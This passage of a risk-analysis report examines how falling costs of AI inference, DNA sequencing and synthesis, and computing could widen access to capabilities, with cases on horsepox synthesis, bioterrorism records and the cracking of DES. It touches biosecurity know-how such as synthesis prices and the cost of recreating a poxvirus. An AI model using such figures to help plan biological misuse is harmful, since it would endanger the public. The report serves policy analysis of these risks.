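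A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. Both figures include AI charges and chip time at $2.50 an hour, and the second also includes the expert's salary at $119 an hour. Forty hours of chip time cost $100, so using it 2.3 times as efficiently saves less than $60. Nearly all of the $8,800 difference comes from the expert's salary. In a field where one experiment costs thousands of dollars, running fewer experiments would matter much more.

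Better engineering lowered the AI charges while list prices stayed the same. A small change that let the provider reuse text it had already processed cut charges for the model under test to about a fifth, with no effect on performance. When a single model handled both design and coding, AI spending on Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $190 to $101 a run, with no measurable loss in performance.

TasteVal tested no laboratory science, and its problems are unusually easy to score. Scoring a solution is reliable and typically takes less than ten minutes, whereas a biological experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons that nobody recorded. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling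 a real improvement from noise, which would be a costly weakness where experiments are expensive to repeat. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 final solutions and found no newly invented components in them.

Judging which research is worth doing may be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans.

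### How much of the bill is inference?

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and inference makes up 20% of that. A tenfold fall in the price of inference cuts its part of the bill from $20,000 to $2,000, a saving of $18,000. Further price cuts can save at most another $2,000, because the other $80,000 stays the same. In general, if a project costs C, inference is a share s of that cost, and the price of inference falls by a factor of k, then

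new project cost = C × (1 − s + s/k)

The project never costs less than C × (1 − s), however large k becomes. If prices fall fivefold a year, which is the low end of the central range for recent years, the first year brings 80% of the most that cheaper inference can ever save on the project.

The share s varies widely. In TasteVal, AI charges made up roughly two thirds of the $282 for an Opus 5.5 run, so a tenfold price cut would bring the run down to about $118. The share is probably also high for purely digital work, such as looking for flaws in software. A $200 Kosmos run in a $50,000 laboratory study is only 0.4% of the budget, so making it free would barely change the study's cost.

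The formula applies to an agent that is already doing the work. The cost can change far more when an agent first takes over work from people. The table follows an invented project that costs $100,000 without AI. In the second row, an agent does three quarters of the expert's work for $2,000. In the third row, it also chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. This optimistically assumes that the TasteVal result carries over to a laboratory.

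| Project | Expert time | Inference | Materials for experiments | Equipment and space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $60,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent replaces three quarters of expert time | $15,000 | $2,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $57,000 |
| Agent also needs fewer experiments | $15,000 | $2,000 | $10,900 | $15,000 | $42,900 |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper | $15,000 | $200 | $10,900 | $15,000 | $41,100 |

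Replacing expert time saves $43,000 after paying for the agent, and running fewer experiments saves about $14,000. The final step, a tenfold cut in the agent's price, saves $1,800. Equipment costs the same throughout, since a project that runs half as many experiments still needs the instruments.

The price of inference would have mattered more earlier. Suppose that when the agent first became good enough, its work cost $45,000, as much as the expert time it replaced. The first tenfold fall in price would then save $40,500, the second $4,050 and the third $405. Falling prices put a project like this within more people's reach mainly while inference is one of its largest expenses. After that, the remaining barriers are the cost of everything else and the skill to use it.

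If experts would refuse to help someone, the money saved understates how much an agent increases that person's access. But that person may be unable to tell which of the agent's interpretations are wrong, so some of the expert time in the table may be harder for a novice to replace than for a company.

A lower cost per experiment doesn't always reduce total spending. Ginkgo's robots made it practical to test 36,000 mixtures, far more than a team working by hand would have attempted. On a smaller scale, an actor with a fixed budget may use the money an agent saves to make more attempts, improving the chance of success without spending more in total.

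### Can a small model do a narrow job as well?

A small model that matched a large one within a single field would make inference even cheaper, and people could run it on their own computers. This already looks feasible for some parts of research, partly because conventional software can do much of the work. Anthropic describes a test in which research agents, including Claude and Biomni, retrieved records from a public sequence database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable data set, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a retrieval program that follows fixed rules. Model size probably matters less with a tool like that.

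Robin also relied more on structure than on a powerful model. It used o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to summarize the literature and form hypotheses. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that the agent almost always called its tools in the same order, so they had it follow a fixed sequence instead of choosing its own actions. Rodriques and Hinks give the older example of PaperQA2, a literature agent built on GPT-4o. It wrote well-cited encyclopedia articles more accurately than people did, although METR had estimated that GPT-4o could handle only software tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes.

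Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that models with extra training on a specialized task beat frontier models at judging pitches for management research. This is evidence that specialized training can improve some kinds of judgment, rather than evidence for small models, and judging pitches is only one step of a project.

Choosing the next experiment seems harder to do cheaply. OpenAI's o1, a leading model in 2024, had 0.07 times the experts' efficiency on TasteVal, which implies it needed about 33 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5. Older models like o1 tended to keep adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Extra reasoning may also pay for itself. It made Claude Opus 5.0 about 1.4 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the margin of error includes no gain. In the invented project, the same improvement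 would save about $6,900 of the original $25,000 in materials and add about $1,000 to the inference bill. Someone who chose a weaker model to save a few hundred dollars could easily waste more than that on experiments.

A user trying to save money would therefore probably use small models for searches and routine analysis, and the best available model for decisions that commit them to significant spending. Until an open-weight model is good enough to make those decisions, the user depends on a company that can refuse the request.

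## How fast did sequencing, DNA synthesis and computing get cheaper?

The cost of sequencing a human genome, or reading the order of its chemical letters, fell about 180,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, or 1.8-fold a year on average. The price of made-to-order synthetic genes fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1999 and 2017, and one large supplier has kept the same list price since 2020. The cost of computing hardware has fallen roughly 1.5- to 1.8-fold a year for decades. These averages are all far lower than for a fixed AI task, whose cost falls five- to tenfold a year. Sequencing costs did fall fivefold a year for about four years, but then almost stopped falling.

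### Two formulas for falling costs

A learning curve is the regular fall of a technology's unit cost. The simpler kind, Moore's law, links cost to time. Its name comes from Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Applied to cost, the law is

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

The yearly rate μ is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. For solar panels it is about −0.12, so the cost falls by 11% a year and halves roughly every six years.

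Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of airplanes, links cost to cumulative production, the total number of units that anyone has ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For solar panels, ω is about −0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, however long the doubling takes.

The two laws can have very different implications for policy. A government that restricts production of something also slows the fall in its price if experience of making it lowers its cost, but not if costs simply fall with time.

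Past data seldom show which law is right. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 23% cost cut per doubling is also a 23% cut every two years, as Moore's law would predict. Whenever cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, the two laws give the same curve, with μ = ω × r. For solar panels r is about 0.32, and −0.38 × 0.32 gives the −0.12 above. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly output varies a lot, because one unusual year makes little difference to a running total.

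Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws on 51 technologies and found that their forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better many years ahead, but few forecasts reached that far. They also based its forecasts on the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even a good fit wouldn't prove that experience lowers costs, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

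### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Moore's law forecasts costs from only a date and a past trend, so it is easy to test. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible starting year, they took six years of data and extended the trend by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

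Their basic formula for the size of the errors is

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the technology's volatility, or how much its yearly rate of change varies. The τ term accounts for surprises that accumulate over time. The τ²/m term accounts for the small error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with each additional year of the forecast.

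The formula gives errors in logarithms, which translate to multiples of the cost. A forecast of transistor costs based on five past changes is typically off by about 30% after one year and by a factor of nearly four after ten. For DNA sequencing, which had the highest volatility of all 53 technologies, the same formula gives a typical ten-year error of more than 90-fold.

The real errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall because good and bad years tend to come in runs. At long horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast. The test probably makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, since Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out.

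They also found that the faster a technology improves, the less steady its improvement tends to be. They guess that this is because investing in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return, or because fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Sequencing improved the fastest and the least steadily.

### Reading DNA

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports since 2001 from the sequencing centers it funds. It estimated that sequencing one human-sized genome cost $95 million in September 2001. By 2022 the estimate was $525, according to Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, though a table in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives $562 for May of that year.

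This decline was uneven. The cost fell about 1.5-fold a year until October 2007, while the centers were refining the method that had produced the first human genome. Then they switched to a new generation of machines. The cost fell 21-fold in one year, from $7.1 million to $343,000, and reached $7,666 in January 2012, an average fall of fivefold a year since October 2007.

Over the next three years, the cost fell by less than half, to $4,211 in April 2015. By July, a new system from Illumina, the main maker of sequencing machines, had cut it to $1,363. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the system's chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. For the next four years, the cost mostly stayed between $1,000 and $1,900. It dropped below $1,000 in late 2019, then fluctuated between about $450 and $950 until the series ended in 2022.

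Rob Carlson, who has tracked the price of DNA technology since 2000, blamed the first plateau mainly on a lack of competition. He argued on his blog, synthesis (2014), that Illumina was effectively setting prices for the whole industry and had no reason to cut them until a serious competitor appeared. Sequencing centers had to buy their machines and supplies, so suppliers' prices were part of their costs. But the 2015 drop came from Illumina itself, which suggests that a dominant supplier can delay a fall in price without preventing it.

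Forecasts that extended the recent trend would have been badly wrong at either turning point. In October 2007, the trend over the previous six years implied a cost of about $1.2 million by January 2012, roughly 150 times the actual cost. In January 2012, the trend over the previous four years implied a cost of about $41 by April 2015, roughly a hundredth of the actual cost.

The series also shows that the cost of a unit can fall faster than the cost of the finished product. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome from the centers' average cost of reading a million letters, not from the bills for particular genomes. It multiplies that average by 3,000, because a human genome has 3,000 million letters, and then by the number of times a machine must read each letter to give a good result. The old machines needed to read each letter about six times. Most of the new ones read shorter pieces, so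 they needed to read each letter 30 times. As a result, between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million letters fell 26-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only 5.3-fold.

Real projects cost even more, because NHGRI counts only labor, chemicals, machines, overhead and the first stage of data processing. It leaves out quality control, the management of individual projects, computing equipment and the development of new methods. It also leaves out the downstream analysis that may be a scientist's whole reason for sequencing a genome, including putting the pieces in order, finding where the genome differs from others and working out what the differences mean.

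The dog genome, which is about the size of a human one, cost about $30 million to sequence over the life of the project. NHGRI estimated that sequencing a genome of that size cost $13.8 million in October 2005, the year the dog genome was published. Part of the gap exists because much of the work took place in earlier years, when sequencing was more expensive.

Sequencing a human genome is also cheap today partly because a reference genome already exists. Scientists usually make sense of the short pieces by comparing them with the reference, and NHGRI estimates that producing the first human one cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". A species with no reference genome costs more to sequence, because the machine has to read each letter more times.

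Newer prices come from sellers and users, and they vary. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sequencing's Best Bang for the Buck* lists $2,050 for a batch, which works out at about $490 per human genome, including advice and support. *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a guide for planning experiments, assumes $3 per billion letters, or about $270 per genome, and counts sample preparation separately. Komadina reports that Illumina reached $200 per genome in 2023. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single series will replace NHGRI's, because laboratories now combine several methods that produce different kinds of data.

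### Writing DNA

DNA synthesis means building a strand of DNA with a chosen sequence. Carlson has collected its prices by calling people and searching journals and technical notes, and other writers have named the resulting graphs "Carlson curves". The graphs mainly cover oligonucleotides (oligos), which are short single strands, and synthetic genes, which are longer, double-stranded pieces that companies assemble from oligos.

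According to Carlson (2022), the price of synthetic genes fell from $25 per base, or letter, in 1999 to $4 in 2003 and $0.02 in 2017. The fall was uneven here too. The price fell only about 1.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2014, from $0.39 to $0.15, then fivefold over the next two years. The price of oligos made by the standard method fell much more slowly, from $0.30 per base in 2000 to $0.05 in 2017, or about 1.1-fold a year.

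DNA sequencing got cheaper much faster than DNA synthesis. Between 2003 and 2017, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell more than 100,000-fold, while the price of synthetic genes fell 200-fold and the price of standard oligos (short synthetic strands of DNA) fell threefold.

Carlson's explanation starts with demand. Each new generation of electronic devices needs more transistors than the last, so chip makers can cut the price of a transistor and still sell more chips. A customer who has found the right DNA sequence, however, may never need to order it again, since one copy is in principle enough to make billions of products. Demand for synthetic DNA has grown, but the price per base has fallen about as fast, and in 2022 Carlson thought the industry's revenue had hardly grown in ten years. Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* cites market research that put worldwide sales in 2014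 at $241 million for oligos and $137 million for genes. An industry that small probably has limited money to spend on better methods.

According to Carlson, by 2014 labor, rent and insurance had come to cost oligo producers more than materials did. He expected costs to fall little further unless someone replaced the human labor or the chemistry that the whole industry relied on.

Carlson's figures are prices, and companies often sell DNA below cost. Some did so until they went bankrupt. Others do so deliberately, to attract customers for their other services or to keep their production lines large enough for their own projects. Part of the fall in price may therefore reflect investors' losses. Carlson writes that "there is no technological determinism here" and warns that prices could rise if companies stop accepting those losses or if competition weakens.

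List prices have stopped falling for at least some products. A 2020 prospectus from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, excerpted in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, gives a standard price of $0.07 per base pair for its simplest genes. Twist's *Gene Synthesis* page still offers gene fragments from $0.07 in 2026. But delivery has become faster. It took six to nine business days in 2020, and in July 2025 Twist announced that it would ship fragments in as little as two.

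Other sellers charge the same or more. Elegen (2025) advertises DNA from $0.07 per base pair. *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* (2026) found published prices for four companies in August 2026, ranging from $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair with a median of $0.11. These are starting prices, and a long or complicated sequence can cost more.

A base pair consists of two bases, one on each strand, so Carlson halves a price per base pair to compare it with his own figures. A price of 7 cents per base pair is then 3.5 cents per base, more than the 2 cents in his table for 2017. List prices and survey prices aren't strictly comparable, since large customers may get discounts, but there is no sign of a further fall.

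Oligos, the short DNA strands used to assemble genes, may now be much cheaper than the finished genes. In his latest update, on synthesis (2025), Carlson writes that companies can now assemble genes from oligos made in very small volumes, which reportedly cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base. He warns that this price is hard to pin down. If it is roughly right, the raw oligos account for less than half of what a customer pays for a gene.

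The gene itself is also a small part of the cost of many projects. In 2014, Carlson described a customer who had bought an enormous amount of synthetic DNA over ten years and thought that another tenfold fall in price would let him pay someone else to do all the assembly. Carlson replied that the customer needed DNA that worked inside a particular organism, and that most of the cost came from putting it there and testing the result. He therefore didn't expect orders to rise much until building, testing and measurement became cheaper too.

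### Computing

Computing has become cheaper more steadily than DNA technology. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell about 1.6-fold a year over 38 years, or roughly a hundred million-fold in total. The cost of computer memory fell at nearly the same rate over 37 years, and the cost of hard disks fell slightly faster over 20. Transistor costs fell more slowly than sequencing costs, but the rate varied much less from year to year.

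For AI, the more relevant measure is how much computing a dollar buys on the specialized chips that train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that this has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its researchers divided the total maximum computing speed of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about a third each year and halves every 1.7 years.

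This growth also came in bursts. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The pace looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is again a rise of about 49% a year over nine years.

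Price and cost differ for chips as well. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The estimate compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. The advantage would probably be smaller for an outside buyer of Google's chip. The estimate also uses the speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

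### What the older curves suggest about AI

| What got cheaper | Period | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | 1.8-fold |
| Sequencing, fastest stretch | October 2007 – January 2012 | 5-fold |
| Sequencing, slowest stretch | July 2015 – August 2019 | None |
| Synthetic genes | 1999–2017 | 1.5-fold |
| Gene fragments, one supplier's list price | 2020–2026 | None |
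| Standard oligos | 2000–2017 | 1.1-fold |
| Transistors | 38 years | 1.6-fold |
| Computing on AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold |
| A fixed AI task | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |

The AI figure in the table covers less than two years, so the years when sequencing costs fell fastest are a fairer comparison than the 21-year average. Sequencing costs fell fivefold a year for several years and then hardly moved for several more. AI prices may not follow the same pattern, because the sequencing centers achieved most of their savings by switching to one new kind of machine, whereas AI has become cheaper through many separate improvements to models, chips and software, which may not all stop at once. But better chips alone would cut prices only about 1.5-fold a year, so if the other improvements slowed down, AI prices would fall much more slowly than they do now.

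The prices of reading and writing DNA diverged for well over a decade, even though both technologies work on the same molecule. There is even less reason to expect the price of laboratory work to follow the price of AI, so anyone assessing whether a hazardous project has become affordable would have to price each part separately.

Farmer and Lafond's results also give a rough idea of how uncertain an AI price forecast should be. Suppose a forecaster has seen three yearly price changes that average a fivefold fall, and predicts a 25-fold fall over the next two years. No technology in their data improved that fast, so this calculation extrapolates well beyond their evidence. They fitted two curves to the link between speed and volatility, and the one that implies less uncertainty at this speed gives a typical error of about a factor of four. There would then be roughly a two in three chance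 that the real fall was between sixfold and a hundredfold, so that a task that costs $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $1,600 in two years.

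## Did cheaper biology and computing widen the circle of users and misusers?

Cheaper tools helped bring many more people into biology, but most people who do advanced work have scientific training, and known attacks with biological agents have stayed rare. Access widened further in computing. In 1998, a small nonprofit broke a cipher that US officials had said could be broken only with a multimillion-dollar network of computers. By 2012, members of the public could break it through an online service.

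### Who took up the cheaper tools

The biologist Roger Brent estimated that about 300 people had altered DNA by 1975 and more than 350,000 by 2010, according to *About DIYbio.org*, a history of a network for amateur biologists. The number grew more than a thousandfold, or about 20% a year. Cheap synthetic DNA can explain only part of that growth, because Carlson's earliest price for a synthetic gene is from 1999, 24 years into the period. The estimate also covers everyone who had ever altered DNA, so it could only go up.

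Many students now learn these methods before they graduate. In 2024, more than 400 teams from over 50 countries and regions entered iGEM, the largest competition in synthetic biology (the engineering of living things for new purposes), according to iGEM (2024). The Hoover Institution reports 4,600 students in 400 teams for 2025, so participation was broad but no longer clearly growing. These students work under supervision. iGEM excluded amateur teams in 2009 because no formal safety framework existed for people outside institutional laboratories. The Public Health Agency of Canada sits on a committee that reviews the teams' safety forms.

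Counts of amateur biology laboratories don't suggest a boom as tools became cheaper, although amateurs should have benefited most because they often pay for their own experiments. DIYbio.org began in 2008 with about 25 people. doc.surf's *Do it yourself biology* cites an estimate of 50 amateur laboratories worldwide in 2014. The price of synthetic genes fell more than sevenfold between 2014 and 2017, and the movement's online directory has more recently listed 64 laboratories. The two counts may use different definitions.

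Some of these laboratories have closed. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 amateur biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022. One British member thought the "craze" had peaked around 2016–17. By 2022, only two community laboratories in Britain had regulatory approval to work with genetically modified organisms.

One Canadian founder had started his laboratory for $3,000, so equipment wasn't the main obstacle. Organizers complained about rent, unpaid work and a shortage of people to teach newcomers. One compared laboratory training to an apprenticeship, in which beginners shadow someone experienced as part of a full-time job, and said this was much harder to offer outside an institution.

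The people who do join tend to have scientific training. In a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites, 76% of respondents had a natural science degree or were studying for one. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that the members who do more sophisticated experiments are mostly trained biologists. According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, most community laboratories allow only work at the lowest biosafety level, which poses no significant health risk.

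The number of companies making DNA shrank as the number of users grew. Carlson writes that most companies that once sold made-to-order DNA or genes no longer exist, and that nobody sold new synthesis machines for a decade after 2011. Users therefore got access to cheap synthesis mainly by ordering DNA from the companies that remained.

Recent growth at Twist Bioscience, one of the surviving suppliers, has come mostly from customers ordering more. It shipped about 369,000 genes in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, while its customer count rose only 7%, to about 2,650, according to Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience*. In the previous quarter, by the company's own count, it shipped 32% more genes to 6% more customers. One customer may be a university or a large company, so the customer count could miss many new users. Still, a rise in orders does not necessarily mean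 an equal rise in the number of people who can make use of DNA.

### What the misuse record can show

Counts of biological attacks depend heavily on what researchers include. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, and 24 other crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015. Many of the recorded events were hoaxes or threats, or hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, with five deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a lower count of 33 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019.

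*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest count, with 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, which caused 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Chemical agents featured in 434 events and killed 965 people. The database includes plans and threats, and it classifies each event by the agent the attacker intended to use, so some of the people counted as biological attackers may never have had a biological agent.

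Deaths therefore stayed low while the price of synthetic genes fell more than a thousandfold. This is only weak evidence that cheap DNA is safe, because much of the record concerns older methods. Ricin, a natural plant toxin, is the most common agent in Tin and colleagues' data, with 51 events. Older methods have also caused far more harm than the counts since 1990 suggest. In 1984, members of a religious sect in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars, sickening hundreds of people. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, call it one of the largest incidents of bioterrorism in US history. The attack injured several times as many people as all the biological events that Tin and colleagues counted over the following decades.

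When attacks are this rare, a rise in the danger can go unnoticed for years. If deadly bioterrorism happened once every 40 years on average, roughly in line with the single case between 1972 and 2014, and something then tripled the rate, the next ten years would still pass without a deadly attack about 47% of the time (e^−0.75). If investigators recognized only half of all attacks, they would see none in about 69% of such decades. Investigators probably do miss some attacks, since a covert one can resemble a natural outbreak. Tin and colleagues also say that their public sources probably miss events in countries that restrict reporting.

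When few people are capable of an attack, it is also likely that none of them will attempt one. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, as in the earlier hypothetical example, Brent's 350,000 people would include an average of about 0.35 attackers. Even if all of them had the skill to cause mass harm, there would most likely be no attacker among them. A few decades without a disaster caused by trained biologists therefore can't show what would happen if far more people had their abilities.

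### The horsepox debate

In 2017, news broke that a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had recreated the extinct horsepox virus using DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which the world eradicated in 1980. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* put the cost at about $100,000 plus labor.

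That figure is a poor guide to what similar work would cost a beginner, because it leaves out the experts' time and the team already had a university laboratory. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), their reply to critics, Noyce and Evans wrote that the work required advanced training, insider knowledge and "infrastructure that is not widely accessible". They had an obvious interest in stressing this, but the next case doesn't contradict them. A company later synthesized another relative of smallpox, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). Both cases show that well-equipped professionals could do such work without a state program, but neither is evidence that amateurs could.

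Much of the debate was about whether anyone should have published the research. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* describes letters urging journals to reject the paper, which PLOS ONE published in January 2018. Critics quoted in Kupferschmidt's *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper* (2018) called the work a "mistake" and a "stunt". Noyce and Evans defended it as research toward a safer smallpox vaccine. They argued that skilled scientists could already learn what they needed from earlier papers, and that governments should control dangerous pathogens instead of trying to stop the technology.

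*Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that nobody had a clear or routine process for weighing the risks before publication. An American company had paid for the research, but US rules on research with potential for misuse did not cover private funding or work done abroad. Noyce and Evans replied that they had obtained approval from their institution, informed the World Health Organization and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. But the agencies evaluated it because the researchers asked them to, which tends to support NTI's argument, and voluntary review is least likely to catch someone who means harm.

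### How a cipher lost to cheap hardware

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data in 1977. It scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 binary digits, which gives 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone who can try them all will find the right one, so DES could protect data only while that much computing was too expensive for attackers.

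In the 1990s, US officials claimed that foreign governments couldn't read messages encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), or that decrypting one would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to disprove this in 1997, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). The group connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. The project took less than a year and cost under $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design.

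In July 1998, the machine won a public code-breaking contest by finding a key in 56 hours. EFF reports that it tried more than 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, it had covered about a quarter of the possible keys, and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. One machine in a private building was much easier to hide than such a large collaboration. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, pointed out that nobody could conceal the collaboration, so it was useless for attacking real secrets.

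Transistor costs fell 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, hardware that cost $250,000 in 1998 would have cost about $350 in 2012. That year, two security researchers released a cloud tool that let the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Crack*.

Defenders could prepare for this because scientists had warned for twenty years that DES's key was too short, and anyone could estimate from the number of keys and the price of chips when a search would become affordable. Defenders also knew that a longer key would fix the problem, since each extra bit doubles the attacker's search but adds little work for the legitimate user. The US standards agency, NIST, started looking for a new cipher in 1997, before EFF had finished its machine, and adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In the meantime, users could apply DES three times with different keys.

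The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so an attacker has to search 2^72 times as many possibilities as with DES. If hardware costs kept falling 1.6-fold a year, it would take more than a century to offset that increase. This assumes that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, which could suddenly make a cipher cheap to break.

Even with a substitute available, replacing DES took years. In late 1997, an industry survey found DES in 747 encryption products. NIST didn't withdraw the standard until 2005, and the 2012 tool attacked a login system that still depended on DES keys. A new cipher also couldn't protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

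### Why export controls failed

The US government also tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad by requiring licenses to export it. This was easier when encryption needed special hardware or a mainframe that cost millions of dollars. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers' computers weren't powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program for personal computers, and copies soon reached other countries.

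EFF worked around the same controls by publishing the full design of its code-breaking machine only as a printed book, because putting it online might have been a crime. A research group at KU Leuven in Belgium then scanned the book's code back into a computer, according to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

The controls failed partly because computers were cheap and partly because foreign companies also sold encryption. Of the 747 products with DES, 281 were foreign, so customers abroad didn't need an American supplier. US companies were losing sales under a policy that couldn't keep the technology in the country, and the government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000. The failure probably did more good than harm, since encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A similar failure to control a tool for attack would be much worse.

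### How well the comparisons fit AI

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse a request, as a supplier of made-to-order DNA can. This comparison is reassuring only while no open-weight model can do the same dangerous work, because an open-weight model can spread as PGP did.

AI could also widen access to biology in a way that cheap DNA did not, by answering beginners' questions at any hour. Lower DNA prices did not ease the shortage of teachers that Eireiner's interviewees described. AI may therefore widen access more than the slow growth of amateur laboratories would suggest. But if beginners mainly need someone to watch them work and correct their technique, written advice may not help much.

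Defenders would have less time than they had with DES. NIST withdrew DES eight years after it began looking for a replacement, and transistors became about 43 times cheaper in that time. The cost of a fixed AI task would fall by the same factor in 20 to 28 months at the recent rate of five- to tenfold a year.

A harmful biological project that relied on AI would come with less warning than code-breaking machines did. Cryptographers could count the possible keys a machine would have to try before anyone built one. No similar calculation is possible for the biological project, because nobody knows in advance how capable a model would have to be or how often its work would fail. There may also be no falling price to watch until some model can do the job, and by then the danger already exists.

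The DES case fits cyberattacks fairly well, since developers can patch a flaw once someone has found it. It fits biology badly because nobody can replace the human immune system the way NIST replaced DES. Vaccines can protect against a known disease, but someone has to manufacture them and deliver them to each person. Few people today are immune even to smallpox, a threat governments have known about for decades, and MIT Media Lab describes reserves of the vaccine as limited.

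## How does a lower cost turn into a larger number of actors?

A tenfold fall in the cost of a capability might multiply the number of actors who can afford it by ten or thirty, or might add none, depending on how much money potential actors have. It also lets actors who could already afford the capability do more with the same budget. The added danger depends on how many of all these actors want to do harm, which is harder to estimate than the cost or their budgets.

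### Two effects of one price fall

Pilz and colleagues describe training a model as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and operations produce performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce with current algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved every nine months the computing needed to reach a given score in image recognition. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold yearly fall for the image classifier described earlier.

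As costs fall, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. There is also a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the actors who were already ahead advance too.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects interact. Suppose training costs fall tenfold every two years, and a model with some dangerous capability would cost $10 billion to train today. A large developer can spend $1 billion on a model, a smaller company $10 million and an individual $10,000. The developer reaches the capability in two years, the company in six and the individual in twelve. By the time the company reaches it, the developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $1 trillion to train today. The company stays four years behind, because its budget is a hundredth of the developer's and a hundredfold fall in cost takes four years.

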